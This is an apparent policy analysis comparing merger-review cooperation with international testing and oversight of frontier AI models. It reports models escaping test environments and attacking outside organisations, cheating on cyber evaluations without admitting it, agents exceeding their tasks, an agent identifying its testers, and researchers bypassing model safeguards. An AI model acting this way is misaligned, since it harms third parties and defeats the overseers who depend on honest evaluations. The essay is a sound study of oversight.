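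The network's first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. It tells testers to define what they want to measure, choose suitable questions, and check a sample of the automated marks against human judgement. When comparing models, testers should mark all the answers in the same way, but they may ask each model the questions differently, because a model can do badly with an unsuitable prompt even if it is capable of the task.

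This is useful common ground, but it covers little of what a government would want to know before a release. The guidance leaves out:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of AI agents
- studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, compared with a search engine, for instance
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- the interpretation of results

The AI Security Institute reports that the network plans to work on agents next. But members so far have little agreed basis for trusting each other's answers to questions such as whether an amateur can use a model to make a biological weapon.

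### Two proposals for stronger oversight

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories want mandatory testing before release and assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

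The statement also calls on United Nations members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The reported text does not give this body power to approve or prohibit a model. It would be similar to the ICN, but with inspectors to check compliance. This is far less ambitious than the proposed world merger authority, and so perhaps easier to accept.

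But the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign, and nearly all the leading models come from American and Chinese developers. The signatories could require tests of models sold in their own markets, as the Commission can already do in some circumstances, but they could not make the American government let foreign experts see a model that it wanted to keep secret.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and is trying to get members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. All six absent countries are members. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four aims: people should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the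 public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Of the announcement's aims, independent checks matter most for joint review, but it does not specify which experts would carry them out, whether developers would have to wait for them, or whether one country would accept another's findings. AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, some of which could come to rely on its tests. Those countries would then depend on AISI keeping its access to American models, which was in doubt as recently as September.

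A developer could also meet an agreed standard in full and still release a dangerous model. AISI has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British plan needs both the United States and China. An agreement without them could still help other governments test models together, but it would leave out the two governments best placed to stop a release at its source.

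### What a government would need before trusting a foreign test

Governments could rely on each other's tests without waiting for a global agreement. Suppose the Australian government wanted to rely on AISI's tests of a new American model. Experience with merger review suggests four conditions for doing this, although applying them to AI is an inference.

**Common methods.** Australia would need to know that AISI had measured the right thing and had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. Australia's AI Safety Institute contributed to the network's guidance, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), so the two institutes already agree on part of what this requires.

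They would also need to agree on how certain a result must be. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its true score runs from 74% to 89%. If Australia treated any model above 85% as dangerous, this test would not show that the model was below the limit. If the score stayed at 83%, AISI would need to ask about 1,400 questions to bring the top of the interval down to 85%.

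An authority relying on another's test would need more than the score. ISED recommends that testers disclose the test's purpose and method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty of the result and any conflict of interest. It accepts that testers should withhold some details from the public, such as dangerous questions and working ways around safeguards, but suggests that they could send these securely to trusted governments, including members of the network.

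Australia could check AISI's work without repeating all of it by asking for the model's answers and marking a random sample itself. If AISI had marked one answer in 20 wrongly, a sample of 60 would contain at least one mistake about 95% of the time. This check would find errors in marking but not a badly chosen test, so Australia should also run a few tests of its own.

**Equal treatment of foreign users.** The CMA will wait for a foreign authority only if the remedy is likely to protect British consumers too. A government relying on foreign tests should likewise make sure that its residents will get the same model with the same safeguards, and that the tests cover their languages.

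An authority that relies on another's review would also want some assurance that the foreign government would not suddenly cut off access to the models. After the American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, members of the Dutch parliament asked whether users had lost access through a purely American decision, with no European say or right of appeal. The state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed that they had. Comity would at least have required the American government to consider the effects abroad before it acted.

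Governments that rely on American tests might also not be told everything the tests find. The NSA, which has a central role in the American framework, gathers foreign intelligence and might want to keep a software weakness secret so that it could use it itself. Partner governments would therefore need a clear promise about which findings they would receive, and even then they could not easily check that they had received them all.

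**A right to reopen.** The CMA keeps the right to open an investigation until four months after a merger is complete and public. A fixed period would suit frontier models less well, because users may find a way around a safeguard at any time and developers often update their models. It would make more sense to tie the right to events. Australia could look at a model again if the developer changed it substantially, if someone defeated an important safeguard, if a serious incident occurred, or if AISI withdrew its findings. AISI would have to tell Australia promptly about any of these.

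Reopening a review helps only if the government can act on the result. AISI still cannot restrict a model, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law.

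## National interest in review decisions

A government that relies on another country's review is also trusting that country's motives. Merger law requires a competition authority to assess whether a deal would harm competition, but the authority's government may care more about a national manufacturer, jobs or a trade negotiation. If the law does not allow such reasons, the authority is unlikely to cite them in its ruling.

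### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, 1997

In the dispute over Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas, the United States and the European Union each had a company to protect. Boeing was one of the largest American exporters. Its main competitor was Airbus, then a consortium of French, German, British and Spanish manufacturers.

The FTC cleared the deal on 1 July 1997. The commissioners in the majority wrote that they had no power to approve a harmful merger on the grounds that it might help American trade. They did find Boeing's 20-year contracts to be the exclusive supplier of American Airlines, Delta and Continental potentially troubling.

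The European Commission objected to the same contracts. By its figures, Boeing already had 64% of the market for large passenger jets, and McDonnell Douglas would add another 6%. Three days after the United States cleared the merger, officials from the 15 member states unanimously backed prohibiting it.

President Clinton then said publicly that the United States had options of its own if the EU blocked the deal. American officials discussed tariffs on European aircraft, limits on transatlantic flights and a complaint to the WTO. About a week before the Commission's decision, Boeing agreed not to enforce the exclusive contracts and to sign no new ones for ten years. It also promised to run the McDonnell Douglas passenger aircraft business as a separate company for ten years and to license patents from publicly funded research to competitors. The Commission approved the merger on 30 July.

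Each authority's reading of competition law matched its own side's industrial interest, so the outcome alone cannot show whether law or interest mattered more. The Commission's concern about Boeing's contracts was real, since the FTC had noticed them too. But Boeing had not needed the merger to sign them, and Airbus gained the most when they ended. The American threats may have made the Commission more willing to accept promises instead of a sale. Another, simpler reason was that no other manufacturer wanted to buy the failing passenger aircraft business.

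### Two Chinese reviews

China's Anti-Monopoly Law requires the reviewing authority to consider a merger's effect on "national economic development" as well as on competition. In 2013 the Ministry of Commerce, which then reviewed mergers, applied this law to the merger of Glencore, a Swiss commodity trader, and Xstrata, a mining company.

China imports much of its copper, and the ministry feared that the merged company would control too much of the supply, although it would sell only about 12% of the copper concentrate China bought. The European Commission had found a problem only in zinc. The ministry made the companies sell Las Bambas, a large copper mine under development in Peru, to a buyer it approved. They also had to offer Chinese customers at least 900,000 tonnes of copper concentrate a year until 2020. A consortium led by a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company bought the mine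 in 2014 for about $6 billion.

Every competition authority protects its own country's customers, so a supply promise limited to China is not suspicious in itself. The sale of the mine went beyond protecting customers, because it gave a Chinese group ownership of a resource that China wanted. The ministry did not require a Chinese buyer. But the law allowed it to consider economic development, so companies had fair warning that it might.

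Qualcomm, an American chip designer, agreed in 2016 to buy NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, and later raised its offer to $44 billion. By early 2018, eight of the nine authorities whose approval it needed had cleared the deal, and only China's remained. In July, the United States imposed its first large tariffs on Chinese goods. Qualcomm's deadline passed on 25 July without a Chinese decision, and it gave up the deal and paid NXP $2 billion in compensation.

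The Chinese authority said that Qualcomm's proposed remedies had not solved the competition problems, and the commerce ministry denied any link to the trade dispute. That December, after a meeting between the two presidents, the White House reported that Xi Jinping was open to approving the deal if Qualcomm proposed it again, but Qualcomm had already abandoned it. If the American account is accurate, the authority's competition objections were less firm than it had suggested. Delay is a convenient way to apply pressure because the authority never has to publish a theory of harm, and the companies have no decision to appeal.

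### Open and hidden reasons

Many countries allow officials to consider more than competition when reviewing mergers. In Britain, ministers once decided merger cases under a broad public-interest test. Since the Enterprise Act 2002, the competition authority has decided most cases on competition alone, and ministers may intervene only for listed reasons. Chisholm and Jung, both then at the Competition and Markets Authority, draw lessons from this history for other countries in *The Public Interest and Competition-Based Scrutiny of Mergers* (2014).

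Lloyds TSB's takeover of the failing bank HBOS in 2008 shows how the British system works. The Office of Fair Trading published its finding that the merger was likely to harm competition in current accounts and mortgages. The business secretary approved it anyway to protect financial stability, which the government had added to the list of public-interest grounds for this deal. Customers could see both the likely harm to competition and who had decided to accept it.

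| Case | Interest other than competition | Did the law allow it? | Who answered for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lloyds TSB and HBOS, Britain, 2008 | Financial stability | Yes | A minister, in a published decision |
| Glencore and Xstrata, South Africa, 2013 | Jobs at the merged company | Yes | The competition tribunal, which limited the job cuts |
| Glencore and Xstrata, China, 2013 | Economic development | Yes | The ministry, in a ruling mostly about competition |
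| Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm, US, 2018 | National security | Yes, under a separate law | The president, in a published order |
| Qualcomm and NXP, China, 2018 | Possibly a trade dispute | Not expressly | Nobody, because there was no ruling |

An authority that openly applies a public-interest test can still make a bad decision, but its foreign counterparts can tell which part of the ruling rests on evidence about the market. If the authority hides its real reason, a foreign counterpart may spend months trying to resolve a disagreement about market shares that does not affect the outcome.

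### Pressure on the CMA

Governments can also influence an authority without intervening in a particular case. On 21 January 2025 the British government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said the government wanted someone who shared its aim of economic growth. The law's competition test did not change, and the chair does not decide individual mergers.

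The CMA intervened less afterwards. It opened very few in-depth investigations in 2025, and the one into Getty and Shutterstock did not begin until November. Under its new "wait and see" policy, it also left more global deals to foreign authorities.

It is harder to say how much of the fall the change of chair caused. New rules that took effect three weeks earlier had removed some smaller mergers from the CMA's jurisdiction. The CMA had also begun to soften by December 2024, when it approved the merger of the mobile networks Vodafone and Three in return for promises about investment and prices, a behavioural remedy of the kind it used to avoid. But officials who had just seen the government remove their chair would know what it wanted without being told. That kind of influence does not show in rulings, although the government at least stated its priorities in public.

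### Is EU merger control protectionist?

Famous disputes are a poor guide to how often national interest decides a case, because people remember them for their politics. Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick's *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* instead examines more than 5,000 mergers that companies reported to the European Commission between 1990 and 2014. Earlier studies used samples of 96 to 245 cases.

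They recorded the nationality of each buyer and target and tested whether the Commission challenged some combinations more often than others, controlling for factors such as deal value. Their summary for ProMarket reports dozens of regressions with different definitions and controls. None showed that the Commission intervened more often, or more extensively, when a foreign or American company bought a European one. If anything, it challenged foreign buyers slightly less.

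This is strong evidence against a general bias, but it does not show that the Commission was unbiased in every case, and Bradford and her co-authors do not claim that it does. Protectionism in a few very large deals would barely change an average over 5,000. The study's data also cannot include foreign buyers who expected trouble and never made an offer.

The study is also hard to apply to the disputes that started the argument, because its headline comparison sets foreign purchases of European companies against all other deals. Boeing and McDonnell Douglas were both American, as were GE and Honeywell, so their mergers fall into the comparison group. The fear in those cases was that the Commission was protecting European competitors such as Airbus and Rolls-Royce, not preventing a foreign takeover of a European company. The tests on foreign buyers in general do cover such deals, but they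 do not distinguish mergers that threatened a European rival. Some earlier research with much smaller samples had found the Commission tougher on foreign buyers when the merger threatened a European rival.

The Commission has also ruled against European champions. In 2019 it blocked the merger of Siemens's and Alstom's rail businesses, which the German and French governments wanted as a counterweight to China's state-owned train maker. *At a Crossroads in EU Merger Control* (Reader) describes pressure from some member states to shelter strategic industries from foreign takeovers. *Can EU merger control resist the turn towards protectionism?* (Bradford, 2023) relies on the same record up to 2014, so the effect of more recent pressure is largely unmeasured.

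### The export controls of June 2026

The clearest case of a government acting on national interest over frontier models is the American order against Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred only foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off within hours.

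The letter was an "is informed" notice, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never on this scale. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was also the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

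Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, yet applied to all foreign nationals. The letter also cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's weights would probably qualify. But an ordinary user only sends questions and gets answers, and never sees the weights or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

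The government has two possible replies. First, a foreign company can train its own model on many of another model's answers (distillation), so access might amount to a slow release of the technology. Second, Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face. However, the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

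Legion, a legal software start-up, sued the government on 23 June. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Legion's developers in Canada had lost access to the models. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the legal question unresolved.

American users got Mythos back first. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that in late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign users had to wait until the controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

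Those cut off included people who defend computer systems, which CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, considers self-defeating. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes the irony that a US memo insisted no supplier should be able to cut the American government off from an important model, yet the order made Anthropic cut off allied governments.

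David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest account of the government's position. On his account, the order was a last resort. After Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said that the bypass method made a cyber weapon usable and that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

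There are good reasons to take this seriously. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain from a false alarm. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads work on breaking safeguards at Britain's AISI, as saying on 9 June that his team had also found a way around the model's safeguards within a few hours. With two more days, the team could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of a malicious task. The model was already on sale to the public, and nothing like a standstill obligation held it back while officials investigated.

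Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known. No tester had yet found a general method of defeating the safeguards. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. AISI reported only progress towards a general method, and Anthropic later built a new safeguard against the Amazon technique, so the weakness was evidently worth fixing. But the letter did not include the government's evidence on how dangerous the weakness was.

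The choice of target raises more doubt than the concern. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. None of this proves a hidden motive, but people are more likely to suspect one when a government publishes no reasons.

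The ban on foreigners also fits the stated danger poorly, since an American criminal could use the same method. Officials may have singled out foreigners simply because the law available to them, export controls, can restrict foreigners but not Americans. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but that Europeans should not read it as a deliberate attack on them. The evidence so far supports him, though the effect on a hospital in Lyon was the same whatever the motive.

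### A licence in all but name

In Lawfare in October, Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner gives the reasoning in an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that openly opposes the administration. No single step created a licence, but the government now influences which standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

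The Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on 26 June, although the think tank is usually much closer to Republicans. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models early, a choice developers used to make themselves. The White House still denied approving releases.

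A request differs from a licence if the company can refuse without being punished. By Sacks's own account, Anthropic refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 and then received an order. This is only one case, and the government may have had a good reason for the order, as the Center for American Progress accepts. Still, lawyers would be unwise to advise a developer that it could safely refuse the next request.

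An informal licence is also harder for a company to plan around or challenge than a formal one. A company seeking approval for a merger knows the legal test, can estimate when the review will end and can usually go to court. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with clear and fair procedures. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards.

### The EU's planned investigations

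The European Commission has been accused of protectionism in merger review, and it may soon face the same accusation over its oversight of AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiries on 14 October.

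Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

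The legal basis is uncertain here too. The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had already disputed the Act's reach in October.

Both companies are American, but that alone is weak evidence of bias, because both had disclosed serious incidents and most leading developers are American. Two cases are too few to repeat the Bradford study. It would be more useful to check whether the Commission sends the same questions to a European developer, such as the French company Mistral, after a similar incident.

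### When the reviewer is also a customer

Competition authorities rarely buy much from the companies they review, but other parts of the government buy a lot from arms makers. When arms makers merge, the United States keeps the roles of customer and reviewer separate. The Defense Department gives its opinion on the deal, and the DOJ or the FTC decides whether to challenge it.

The American framework for frontier models brings these roles closer together. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, decides which models are covered, and it has obvious uses for a model that is good at finding software flaws. Other agencies buy models for their own work. The government also wants American developers to sell more abroad than their Chinese competitors. Because of these interests, officials might be lenient with a model that the armed forces need, or hold back its public release to keep an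 advantage for themselves.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how national interests can complicate safety reviews. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". The Commerce Department issued the June order, and there is no public proof that the dispute influenced it. But a developer negotiating a defence contract now has to wonder whether refusing the government's terms will make its next safety review harder.

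A company in this position may also be slow to complain. GE went to court over the Honeywell prohibition after the deal had collapsed, when it had little left to lose. Anthropic still relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and open conflict with the government could have endangered both. It objected publicly but complied, and a customer sued instead.

There is still an argument for keeping the review with the home government, which knows most about the attackers it faces and can protect the model under its own secrecy laws. The autumn dispute over AISI's access showed how readily that government will put its own systems first, which its citizens would probably expect. Partner governments can accept this and still give its reassurances somewhat less weight, as they would with any reviewer that has a stake in the result.

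### Neutrality towards a company's home

The OECD recommends that authorities review a merger in the same way wherever the companies are based. Britain or the EU could apply this principle almost unchanged to frontier models. If an American and a French model gave the same answers to the same tests and had equally strong safeguards, they would face the same release conditions.

The United States would have more trouble with this principle. CAISSI examines foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour, and officials could reasonably argue that a Chinese intelligence service has more influence over a Chinese developer than over an American one. The principle would allow them to treat the two differently if the evidence supported that argument, but not to assume that a foreign model was dangerous because of its origin, or to excuse a weakness in an American model that they would condemn in a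 Chinese one.

But the principle would not have prevented the most disputed feature of the June order, which discriminated between users rather than developers. Foreign governments would also need a rule giving organisations with the same need and the same security access at the same time. A British hospital that had passed the same checks as an American one would then not have to wait longer for a model that could help it repair its systems.

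No American government is likely to accept either rule without an exception for national security. Even for mergers, most countries keep a separate power to block foreign takeovers on security grounds. It would be more realistic to ask governments to say when they are using the exception. In the HBOS case, the British competition authority published its finding before the minister overrode it. CAISI could likewise tell its partners what its tests had found, and the White House could then say that it was restricting the model for its own reasons. AISI could rely on the test findings even if it disagreed with the restriction.

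## How far the comparison between mergers and models holds

Governments can borrow from merger review only if the release of a frontier model resembles a merger in the ways that matter. The argument for borrowing has five premises:

1. Several authorities review the same thing.
2. The company needs their approval, so it has a reason to cooperate.
3. The authorities apply similar tests.
4. The review comes before the harm.
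5. The thing they reviewed stays the same afterwards.

All five premises are true of most large mergers. If they were also true of frontier models, the methods that competition authorities use should work for models too. The methods depend on different premises, so one false premise would not defeat the whole argument. For instance, officials can usefully compare notes whenever they are examining the same model, but aligning their timetables achieves little if the harm has already happened.

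### Several authorities review the same thing

Frontier models fit this premise better than many mergers do. Two authorities reviewing a merger examine the same contract but often different markets, as they did with robot vacuums in Britain and on the continent. Two institutes testing a model can start from the same weights, and the model's ability to find software flaws is the same in London and Washington. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found it less capable at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models.

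But test results depend on the tools attached to the model, the safeguards in place and the amount of computing power it may use on each task, as well as on its weights. Standard tests cap that computing power. When AISI raised the caps, AI agents solved harder tasks, and frontier models appeared to improve at a different rate. Two institutes with different caps are in effect reviewing different products. They can avoid this by agreeing on the model version, tools and computing cap before they start.

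It is less certain that a frontier model will have several reviewers. More than 20 authorities examined the merger of Praxair and Linde, but few governments can test an unreleased frontier model. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, even AISI had no assured access for 17 days in autumn 2026.

### The company needs their approval

Merging companies cooperate with the authorities because they cannot complete the deal until the review ends, and the authorities may then prohibit it. AI developers rarely have to wait for a review or risk a prohibition. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists things that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the government and the company reach different safety assessments.

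Under a voluntary system, the possibility of disagreement makes developers least likely to submit the models that governments most need to review. A developer loses little by submitting a model it expects to do well, but it has more reason to withhold one that has done badly in its own tests. The CMA avoids this problem because it can review mergers that the companies have not notified.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They discussed licences and a supervisory authority with power to punish developers that broke the rules. Contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though not all of them endorsed every claim.

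Defenders of voluntary testing can point to how much access developers already give. AISI may switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, which lets it measure what a model can do. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the heads of frontier companies have also committed to hosting "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators would get access to a company's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. A merging company is seldom so open, because the officials who read its documents may use them to stop the deal. An institute with no power to punish companies may well be told more.

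Publicity could supply some of the missing pressure. If AISI published a list of every model it had tested before release, customers might ask why a new model was absent. Developers of safe models would then have a reason to take part, and a developer that refused would stand out. This works only if the developer is free to take part, which may not have been the case during the autumn dispute.

The parliamentary committee wants ministers to close the gap in legal powers over access. It also notes that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, beyond Britain's "jurisdictional reach". Past merger reviews suggest that this view is too pessimistic for models sold in Britain. The CMA could review the merger of Getty and Shutterstock, two American companies, because they had British customers. The committee's view is more justified for open-weight models, which Britons can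 download from a developer that does no business in Britain.

So the premise is mostly false now, but legislators could make it true in their own markets, unless a developer's home government barred the developer from sharing the model.

### The authorities apply similar tests

Competition officials have shared the same basic tools for decades. To define a market, they ask whether a single seller of all the products in it could profitably raise its prices by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to another product, officials add it and ask again. They can then measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Five companies with 20% each give a total of 2,000, which rises to 2,800 if two of them merge. Officials in Seoul and Washington may disagree about where the market ends, but they will calculate the same number from the same shares.

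Competition agencies converged without a world competition law to make them do so. *In the absence of global antitrust law* describes the ICN as a virtual network of agencies and gives the WTO some credit for the network, because the WTO's brief work on competition raised interest in new kinds of institution.

Model evaluation is much less settled than merger review. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes a lack of stable scientific consensus to rapid technological change. It adds that developers' new safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management methods and may undermine them.

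Cheating is one reason to doubt the results. A model cheats when it appears to complete a difficult task but has exploited a flaw in the task or the test environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. All five models involved, which CyberScoop names as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, tried to cheat. They did not reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often contained no sign of it. CAISI, as the American centre was then called, also found that agents could use their tools to cheat, and built software to search old test records for examples.

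Cheating that testers miss makes a model look more capable than it is, while a tight cap on computing makes it look less capable. Suppose two institutes each give a model the same 100 tasks. The first allows little computing and counts every completed task. It records 55 successes, ten of them from cheating. The second allows more computing, excludes the cheating and records 60. The scores are only five apart, even though the first institute saw 15 fewer genuine solutions than the second. The institutes should compare their methods before they take much comfort from the similar scores.

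Agents are particularly hard to test. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, conclude that many existing methods suit them badly, because agents act on their own over long periods and pursue open-ended goals. Agents can also learn about the test. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a closed test environment worked out the institute's name, a human operator's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment did not show that the agent behaved differently as a result, but a model that can tell who is testing it could do so. This problem does not arise when regulators examine merging companies' sales figures.

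National institutes have so far agreed on methods only for automated evaluations. According to AISI, nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States, jointly tried out tests of agents in 2025.

Testers, however, can find and correct their mistakes. The Commission could not observe what would have happened if GE had bought Honeywell, but an institute that doubts another's score can quickly run the same test on the same model. Common software makes this easier. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use AISI's free testing framework, Inspect. Methods of testing models could therefore converge faster than merger economics did, although a fault in a shared tool would distort the results of everyone who used it.

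A merger test also needs a legal standard, which better measurement would not supply. Most competition authorities ask whether a deal would substantially reduce competition, and they have decades of decisions on what "substantially" means. Governments have no comparable standard for how much danger from a model is too much. The parliamentary committee finds ten gaps in Britain's system and puts the lack of definitions of acceptable harm first.

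### The review comes before the harm

A merger can do little damage to customers until the companies combine, and the standstill obligation bars them from combining before regulators clear the deal. Pre-deployment review of models is based on a similar assumption, that the danger begins when outsiders get access.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, casts doubt on this. The institute warned that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", and that AI has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee it. A government that first saw a model shortly before release could have been too late to prevent the break-ins during tests that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that year.

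AISI had an incident of its own during a cyber evaluation, when agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By the start of October it could resume most of its work.

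Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can itself cause an accident, so each government that repeats a dangerous test adds to the risk. If every such test carried a 1% risk of an accident, and the risks were independent, five governments that each ran it separately would face a combined risk of 4.9%. Governments therefore have a safety reason to share the results of the most dangerous tests. This reason does not apply to merger review, where an official who reads a company's board papers may leak them, but the investigation cannot itself cause the loss of competition it is meant to prevent.

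The natural answer is to start the review earlier, and some of the industry agrees. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate precautions for research, internal use and customer use. GovAI wants embedded evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluators would cover how a company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do and whether its models are aligned with the company's intentions.

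American officials have also addressed the period before release. NIST, NSA and CISA (the civilian agency that protects American networks) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It gives developers and testers ten practices for incidents in which an agent breaks the limits its operator has set without anyone instructing it to. These include technical controls, monitoring, shutting the agent down, telling the people affected and notifying the government. The practices are voluntary, and AISI likewise says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

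Merger authorities police what companies do before a deal closes, and can fine them for exchanging price lists or running their businesses as one. Reviewers of models could similarly set rules for the testing period. But watching a company's training runs all year is closer to the work of the American bank examiners stationed permanently inside the largest banks than to that of a merger official with one deal and a deadline.

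The premise still holds for much of the harm that governments fear. A criminal who wants help with a weapon usually has to wait until a model goes on sale or someone steals it. A review shortly before release can catch weak safeguards against such misuse, but it comes too late to prevent an accident in the developer's laboratory.

### The thing reviewed stays the same

A merged company changes too. It hires people, drops products and may face new competitors, but the two businesses remain under one owner, and the effect of that common ownership is what the review assessed. If an authority finds a deal harmful after it has been completed, the authority can sometimes undo it. In 2022 the CMA ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a library of animated images that Meta had bought two years earlier. Meta sold it to Shutterstock in 2023 for $53 million, a small fraction of what it had reportedly paid.

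Models change more, and faster, than merged companies do. The developer may retrain a model, or connect it to email, a web browser or a customer's database so that it can do things it could only describe during the tests. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that other companies may also train it further on their own data. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous. If more computing power lets it solve harder tasks, a rich attacker may get more out of it than the reviewers did, and other attackers will be able to do the same as computing gets cheaper.

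Anderljung and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers repeat the risk assessment and update their safeguards whenever important new information about a model's abilities appears. This is sound advice, but somebody has to decide which model updates are big enough to need a full review. Fully reviewing every small correction would be impossible, and a developer that could classify its own updates would be tempted to call a large one small.

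A developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it cut off access within hours. A mistaken approval of such a model is therefore easier to reverse than a mistaken approval of most mergers, as long as the harm was not permanent.

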